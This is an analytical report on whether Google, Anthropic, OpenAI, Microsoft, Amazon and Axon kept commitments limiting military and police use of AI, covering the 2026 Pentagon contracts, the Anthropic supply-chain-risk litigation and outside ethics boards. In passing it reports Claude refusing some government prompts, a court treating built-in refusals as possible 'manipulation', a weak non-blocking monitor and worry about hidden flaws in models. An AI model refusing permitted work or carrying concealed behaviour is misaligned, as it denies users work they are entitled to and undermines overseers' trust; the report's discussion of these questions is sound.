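Later in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). A Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 then gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets a government customer use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's own policy prohibits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

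Google did turn down one piece of military work during this period. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Turner quotes Bloomberg News, which saw records indicating that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

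The 2018 bans no longer applied, but the 2025 principles still called for human oversight. If the records are right, Google gave up a chance at substantial revenue to follow that principle, so this counts as **kept under test**. The example would be stronger if Google had cited the ethics review as its reason.

The classified agreement came ten weeks later. The parties signed it at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google said it had amended an existing contract and was providing access to its models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to them.

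Google has not published the contract. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from The Information, a technology news site that cited one unnamed source. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly oversee and control. But Google gets no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

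The last term undoes much of the one before it. "Should not" expresses an expectation, which experts cited by Nolan think the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to meet. The word "lawful" may also offer little protection, because current US law lets agencies buy people's personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into detailed profiles. In practice, this would amount to mass surveillance.

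Google would also have trouble noticing a violation. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, and Google Cloud announced in May 2025 that customers could run Gemini, its main AI model, at the Top Secret level. Turner's plausible guess is that Google delivers the model to the military's own computers and never sees the requests.

Legal experts also thought the terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He added that unpublished clauses in OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee.

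Google's 2026 deal did not breach the 2018 bans, because Google had already removed them. It is unclear whether the bans would have stopped the deal. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could have defended the sale as it defended Nimbus. That defense would have been harder this time, because militaries use classified networks for work such as weapons targeting, and Google would have had to explain why helping to pick a target does not "directly facilitate injury".

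The outcome for the human oversight promised in Google's 2025 principles is **reinterpreted**. Google kept the principle but counted a sentence it cannot enforce as enough to satisfy it.

### The staff campaign and the resignations

More than 560 employees had signed a letter against the deal by the time it became public, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The letter asked Pichai to "reject any classified workloads", which would also have excluded much harmless work. A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that about a thousand people had signed.

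Turner published the most detailed account of the internal campaign in July 2026. He doubted that ordinary petitions would work and guessed that Google would listen only to a few people it could not replace. So in late February he addressed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking him to stop any deal that crossed red lines on military AI. About 250 colleagues signed in a day or two.

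Dean then joined other researchers in signing a court brief supporting Anthropic. On 18 March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because of the brief and partly because Google had dropped Maven, a military contract, in 2018.

Turner also spent vacation days writing a 25-page proposal for what Google should accept. Under the proposal, Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless people had appropriate control over each attack. A government also could not use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. If a customer insisted on being allowed any lawful use, Google would ask to see the legal memoranda establishing that each use was lawful.

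A seven-person review body would advise on contracts. The cloud division would hold two of the seats, and any delay would be limited to ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have to include any such decision.

On 17 March Turner suggested over lunch that Dean should lead this body, and Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received an evaluation from them. Throughout March, senior managers assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, but he learned from a group chat that it had.

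Turner concludes that Dean probably never threatened to leave, since the contract would otherwise contain at least one binding limit. This inference is weaker than he suggests, because he agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. A contract without binding limits was therefore likely whether or not Dean pushed for them. A threat from Dean might have stopped Google from signing at all, but outsiders can't tell whether he made one. Turner's account is better evidence of what happened to his own proposal than of what Google's executives said to one another.

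Turner also points to a public pledge that DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean signed in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the making, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. He argues that nobody who still holds to that pledge can keep building models for a company that signed this agreement. There is no public evidence that anyone has put Gemini into such a weapon, so calling the pledge breached would go too far. But DeepMind can claim to have kept it only by reading "support" narrowly, so **reinterpreted** seems the fairest label.

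Turner left over the deal. So did René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who wrote that management had "lost its moral compass". By August, several employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean left that month to found a startup with three colleagues, but he has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon.

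Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Sofia Liguori had stopped working when the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and her last day was 20 October.

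Liguori also objected to Nimbus and to the race to deploy AI agents in today's society, which she called "a terrible idea" in the resignation letter quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She spoke out despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who criticised it after leaving.

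### Google's defence

Google has defended the agreement as normal, telling Reuters that offering its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. It also said it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies doing such work, in a statement carried by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and usage policies.

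Demis Hassabis made the boldest defence before the agreement, in TIME's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, from the year Google removed the bans. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said. He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

Hassabis is right that the 2018 principles called for weighing benefits against risks in the first objective and the first ban. But the other three bans had no such test, so his description of the text is wrong. Google had promised not to build weapons even if it thought the benefits were large, and it dropped that promise in February 2025.

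Hassabis's claim is more defensible as a description of Google's conduct. In 2018 the company ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and in early 2026 it apparently still refused to build a drone swarm while agreeing to sell a general-purpose model. But Gemini can now do many things that once required custom military software, so a rule based on a product's main purpose excludes less and less.

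### What changed between 2018 and 2026

Google staff had less leverage in 2026 than they had over Maven. Even the highest count of signatures in 2026 was less than a quarter of TechSpot's figure for the Maven petition. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She also pointed to layoffs. Many employees did not know about the Pentagon deal because management had never clearly told them. DeepMind's UK staff responded by voting to seek a union, the article reported on 5 May.

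Google's competitors had mostly agreed to similar terms. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so Google could reasonably say that its contract was ordinary. Some competitors had also been willing to do military work in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft stayed in the JEDI competition after Google withdrew, but at that time a company that refused such work lost little besides the work itself.

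Government pressure probably made the biggest difference. By April 2026 the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Nolan reports that Google could cite significant legal and business risks if it refused. It also had antitrust cases and many other government contracts to worry about, as Turner warned colleagues in a memo.

The value of the contracts explains much less. JEDI was worth up to $10 billion, fifty times the $200 million ceiling on Google's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. Google gave up its chance at JEDI while the bans were new, and later accepted the Pentagon's terms for what was probably far less money. The comparison is rough, because no outside source has published a price for the 2026 amendment and Google might not have won JEDI.

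Throughout this period, Google's leaders could change the principles whenever they liked, and no outside body could object effectively, particularly after the company dissolved its outside advisory council in 2019. In 2018 thousands of employees provided the opposition that such a body might have. The principles gave employees no formal role, however, and included nothing to replace their influence when it shrank.

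## Limits on military and police use written into contracts and terms of service

Google's weapons pledge bound only Google. When a company puts such a limit into a contract, the customer agrees to it too. If the customer breaks it, the company can usually suspend the service, end the contract or sue. But the customer can also negotiate the wording, and members of the public who relied on the original principle usually can't enforce the contract or even read it.

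The supplier writes the terms of service and most customers accept them unchanged, but a customer as large as an army can ask for its own version.

A supplier also has to notice when a customer breaks a limit, which can be hard. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the protections on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. For the commercial version, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful activity, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a weaker monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. The policy on military use was therefore "a purely contractual limit",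 and the Pentagon could have broken it without Anthropic finding out.

Limits trained into a model can work without monitoring, because the model can refuse a request itself. But customers may see a refusal as a fault. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The government later cited this incident as one of its reasons for distrusting the company.

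### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, which the news site sued to get. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated scenarios, and forecast the risks of upcoming models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the site that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

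Anthropic's contract was for two years. The company's usage policy for military work banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon did not seem to object at first. Lin noted that both bans were in force when the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting.

### What "any lawful use" changes

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memo extended the demand to the Pentagon's other AI suppliers.

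Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is already illegal and that using autonomous weapons under current conditions would probably violate international law. On that view, a contract limited to lawful uses arguably excludes both already, so the dispute over naming them in the contract is puzzling.

One difference between the two wordings is who decides which uses are allowed. Under "any lawful use", the government's own lawyers work out what the law allows, and the permitted uses change if the law does. A named ban stays the same until both parties agree to change it. Anthropic also thought the law was out of date. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

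His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical. Anthropic did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could kill people. Better models could in principle remove that objection, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

### The refusal and its price

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language from December. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the bans.

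Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic announced the rewrite of its safety policy. According to the undisputed account in Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

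On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, the same day Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

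Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

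These are Anthropic's own figures, given in a lawsuit where large losses helped its case. The government replied with news reports of the company's revenue growth in April and June. Lin gave those reports little weight because by then she had temporarily blocked the government's measures. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still saying in September that the designation had cost it billions. The actual loss is unclear, but Anthropic had heard the threat before it refused, so it knew it was risking much more than one contract.

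### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights, without a private company holding a veto. *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compared Anthropic to Boeing selling an F-18 with a list of things the buyer can't bomb, but accepted that Anthropic was free to refuse a sale. The comparison fits the surveillance ban better than the weapons ban, because aircraft makers do tell air forces what their planes can't safely do, and Anthropic was saying something similar about autonomous weapons.

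The Pentagon also worried about depending on a supplier that might object to a particular operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander could reasonably object to having to do that during a battle. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government did not identify any attempt by the company to stop it.

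New versions of Claude are a harder problem than deployed ones. Anthropic can't alter a model that is already on a military network, but it trains each replacement, and the military will want replacements. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but a test could miss something hidden in a model that nobody fully understands. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

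These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but they don't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a law it rarely invokes.

### Two laws and two rulings

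Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts:

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Against Anthropic, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
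| Effect | The designation no longer applies | The designation stays in force |

The government's entire rationale in San Francisco was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not, and the government stopped relying on that claim. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so Anthropic's victory did not oblige the military to accept the two bans.

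The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, even for good reasons. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He did not think it mattered that Anthropic can't access models once they are installed, because the military can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber" without updates.

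Katsas also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Customers can easily ignore a limit that exists only on paper, but under this reasoning, building the limit into the model can count as evidence that the supplier is a security risk.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach",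 according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which could affect how other companies treat their own promises. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, so a company that refused more quietly might lose only the contract. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term". If he is right, any supplier that insists, even quietly, on a limit the Pentagon considers unacceptable risks the same treatment.

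Outside critics have mostly attacked the majority's reading of the law. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors with more uncertainty. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

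On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its four arguments, set out in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), concern the meaning of the law, the lack of advance notice, due process and free speech. Anthropic said the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

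### How much Anthropic had already given up

Some critics think Anthropic gets too much credit for the two bans, because it had already accepted so much other military work. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI kept talking about "firm red lines" long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. She said the records are reason to doubt the contractual limits the companies describe.

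Anthropic had loosened its terms. When it first announced exceptions for government customers, in June 2024, it said that its rules on the design or use of weapons and on malicious cyber operations would still apply. By January 2026, as Lin recorded, its policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic could argue that a lawful military cyberattack isn't "malicious", but this is a generous reading. During the negotiations it then offered to give up most of the remaining restrictions.

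The two bans are also narrow. The first allows the military to use Claude to suggest targets, as long as people decide whether to attack. The second covers only Americans. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's order. Bloomberg News later asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said that he did not know. He was probably being honest, since Anthropic can see little of how the military uses its tools.

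Anthropic's wider restrictions on military use therefore seem to count as **amended**, because the company relaxed them for a customer it wanted. Its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans seem to count as **kept under test**. Anthropic could have had other reasons for keeping these bans, such as retaining staff, but the decision lost it customers it already had, whereas Google lost only a chance of winning JEDI.

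### OpenAI's old ban and new limits

OpenAI started with a broader promise, banning "military and warfare" use altogether in its usage policies until January 2024. It then deleted those words but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. Within days, an OpenAI executive said the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools, and that December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, on defending against drones. The outcome for the old ban is **amended**. OpenAI changed the wording before these deals became public, but so quietly that most people learned of the change from The Intercept.

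OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Altman described the deal as "definitely rushed". The next day OpenAI published its three limits, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound much like the bans the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

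The wording of the contract helps explain the difference. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, pointed out that the limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Hegseth can rewrite that policy. The surveillance clause that OpenAI first published ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, which leaves room for monitoring with a few constraints. If Bullock, the LawAI lawyer, is right about the surveillance guarantee, the limits have some force, but the Pentagon can change part of their meaning without OpenAI's agreement.

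Amodei was harsher, calling the safety measures in the OpenAI deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. OpenAI had just won the business his company had lost, so his opinion is weak independent evidence.

OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic was to see how the military uses its system, because the amended contract that The Intercept obtained lets it put engineers inside the military, including at combatant commands. But the engineers' job is to help the military use the system, and the contract's "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

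Two other documents in the release contained a request that OpenAI minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Outsiders can't check this without the unredacted contract.

There is no public case of the Pentagon asking OpenAI for something its three limits rule out, though the public might never hear of such a request if it happened on a classified network. So far, OpenAI has not visibly lost anything because of the limits.

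The military could also get AI from other companies after Anthropic refused. According to Lawfare, xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model with no restrictions. Google signed a classified agreement in April. When the Pentagon announced further deals in May, DW reported that ChatGPT and other systems would replace Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* noted that these deals were for "lawful operational use" and presumed that the other companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. Anthropic kept its promise, but whether the military can use AI in the ways Anthropic objected to now depends on what its competitors will allow.

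### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Anthropic's dispute was about what a contract should allow. In 2025, journalists reported that a Microsoft customer was doing something the company's terms already banned.

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Three months earlier, the company had said that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but also that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

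After the August report, Microsoft hired an outside law firm. The company reviewed its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. It said it did not read the unit's files, because it treats customers' data as private. The records supported parts of the reporting, such as the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled a set of services for a unit of the ministry.

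A supplier can enforce a limit without reading a customer's data, as long as the customer uses the supplier's own servers and the supplier has the right to switch the service off. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that right in Project Nimbus.

Microsoft's rating is **kept under test**, though it acted late and only after other people had found the evidence. It has not published the value of the withdrawn services, but the loss was probably small for a company of its size because it kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. Doing nothing would also have caused it problems, since employees had been protesting for months. The customer, Unit 8200, also lost less than it might seem. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

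The Israeli government also had much less power over Microsoft than the US government had over Anthropic. It could stop buying from Microsoft, but it couldn't order thousands of American companies to do the same.

### Amazon's halt to police face recognition

On 10 June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service. Researchers had found that such systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, although Amazon disputed their tests of Rekognition. The company said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

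Rekognition runs on Amazon's own cloud, so Amazon can close a police department's account much more easily than Anthropic can stop a military unit from misusing Claude. Amazon has since added its moratorium on police use to its service terms, in a narrower form than it originally announced. The terms cover police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people.

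The narrower wording could matter for other police work. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to find things such as weapons and nudity in images and video. This doesn't require matching faces, so it probably broke neither version of the promise. But someone who remembered only the 2020 headlines might be surprised that the FBI was an Amazon customer for the service.

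The moratorium seems to have cost Amazon little. The company's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month, The Washington Post reported in 2019. Amazon never said how many other police departments used the service. The moratorium also did not put Amazon at a disadvantage to its largest competitors. IBM had left the general face recognition business two days before Amazon's announcement, and Microsoft said the day after the announcement that it would not sell the technology to US police without a federal law.

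Amazon's promise is best labeled **untested**. The company has apparently kept it for more than six years, and it extended the moratorium when it could have let it lapse. But nobody has publicly offered Amazon a police contract so large that refusing it would be a significant loss.

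## Outside ethics boards and oversight bodies

Amazon decides by itself how long its moratorium on police use of its face recognition lasts. Other companies have tried to make their promises more believable by asking outside groups to oversee them. Most of these groups could only give advice, but OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had legal power over who ran each company.

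The five best-documented bodies had very different powers:

| Body | Who chose its members | What it learned in advance | Power to block | What it published | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Google | Nothing, as it never met | None | Nothing | Google |
| DeepMind's health reviewers (2016–2018) | DeepMind | They could examine the health unit's work | None | Yearly reports | DeepMind and Google |
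| Axon's ethics board (from 2018) | Axon | Axon promised to consult it | None | Reports on products | Axon |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board (in November 2023) | The sitting directors | Whatever executives told it | Full, including firing the chief executive | A short statement on the firing | The directors themselves |
| Anthropic's trust (from 2023) | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Certain major actions | Only through the directors it elects | No known reports | Large majorities of stockholders |

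### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, nine months after publishing its AI principles. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) presented the council as a complement to Google's internal reviews. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on matters such as face recognition and biased algorithms, according to GearBrain's *Google takes new AI ethics council back to drawing board* (2019).

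Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, resigned on 30 March, saying the council was not the right place for him to work on AI ethics. Two days later, thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and immigration. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* gives both dates. Google closed the council on 4 April, saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

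Google closed the council before it had given any advice, so the company was not escaping unwelcome advice. But Google had chosen the members itself, and many employees saw no reason to accept its choice. It could have replaced James or asked staff to nominate someone, but closing the council was easier and no rule prevented it.

The promise of a council counts as **amended** because Google publicly withdrew the plan before the first meeting. Google promised instead to get outside opinions in some other way, but that promise is too vague to check.

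### DeepMind's two bodies

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, journalists reported that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The companies did not publish a list of the board's members or any findings. The condition was private, so it does not count as a commitment as defined here, and outsiders have no good way to check whether Google honoured it.

In 2016, DeepMind's health unit appointed nine public figures to review its work with British hospitals, including an app called Streams that warns clinicians about patients with kidney injury. The reviewers had a budget for their own investigations and criticised the company in their public reports.

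In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British unit and that Streams would now be part of a global effort. That is a fair reason to redesign the panel, but a larger project using patients' records seems to need more outside review.

The move was also the kind of decision the reviewers could have examined. DeepMind had promised never to link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services. Critics said handing the team to Google broke this promise, while DeepMind answered that the hospitals still controlled the data. The outcome is **reinterpreted**, because DeepMind kept the wording but took it to allow Google itself to run the service.

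### The advice Axon took

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces. In 2019 the company's ethics board concluded in its first report that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to offer it. Rick Smith, the chief executive, said at the time that face matching "raises serious ethical concerns" and had technical limitations, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

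For about six years, Axon held to its decision not to offer facial recognition on its body-worn cameras. Smith (2025) later recalled in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that police agencies wanted the feature, so Axon was turning down business. The decision is evidence that advisory boards can be more than show. The outcome for that period is rated **kept under test**.

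It is harder to say how much the board was responsible for this. A camera that misidentifies people is a bad product and invites lawsuits, so Axon might have waited anyway. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, credited the board with leading Axon to drop the technology for a time. Nine board members wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they believed they had influenced some of the company's decisions.

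I think it goes too far to say that such boards are only for show, but the chief executive the board was advising in 2019 shared its doubts.

### The advice Axon overrode

Three years later, the board voted against developing Taser-armed drones for schools, an idea Smith had promoted since at least 2019. About a week after the vote, he decided to go ahead, Fortune (2022) reported. Between the vote and his decision came the shooting at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022.

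Axon planned to station the drones in places that might become targets and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. The board "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith went ahead because he thought the drone could save lives and the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

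On 6 June, nine of the 13 members of Axon's ethics board resigned, and Axon halted the project the same day. *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) names all nine.

The departing members said Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). The board had already voted on Taser drones, but only on a much narrower pilot for police officers. A few days' warning of the announcement, even if it left time to object, allowed little consultation. The outcome for the promise to consult is **breached**.

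The members got what they wanted by resigning, after voting had failed to achieve it. Members of an advisory board can embarrass a company by resigning, especially if they are well known and free to explain why, but they can hardly do it twice.

### Face recognition returns

On 2 December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition. While an officer's camera is active, it sends images of the faces of people within about four feet to a cloud service, which compares them with 6,341 people the police have flagged. Officers get no alerts during the trial. The police and Axon say the system deletes images that don't match and that Axon can't see the database.

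Smith defended the trial the same day. He wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that it still put "ethics before deployment". He also called the trial "early-stage field research", which implies that Axon is not yet selling the feature. Testing is a reasonable way to find out whether a technology has improved, but the people walking past the cameras did not volunteer for the trial.

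Barry Friedman, a former chair of the ethics board who was among those who resigned, told the Associated Press that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Biometric Update reported that Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had failed to get approval for the trial. In April 2026 the researcher Kate Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest police surveillance programme of its kind she had seen in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

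Axon has **amended** its 2019 position. Smith had described it as a pause, so ending it openly was not a breach. But the company had never said how accurate the technology would have to become, or who would judge that. By 2025, the board that gave the original advice had lost most of its members.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company's commercial business, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. On 17 November, it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

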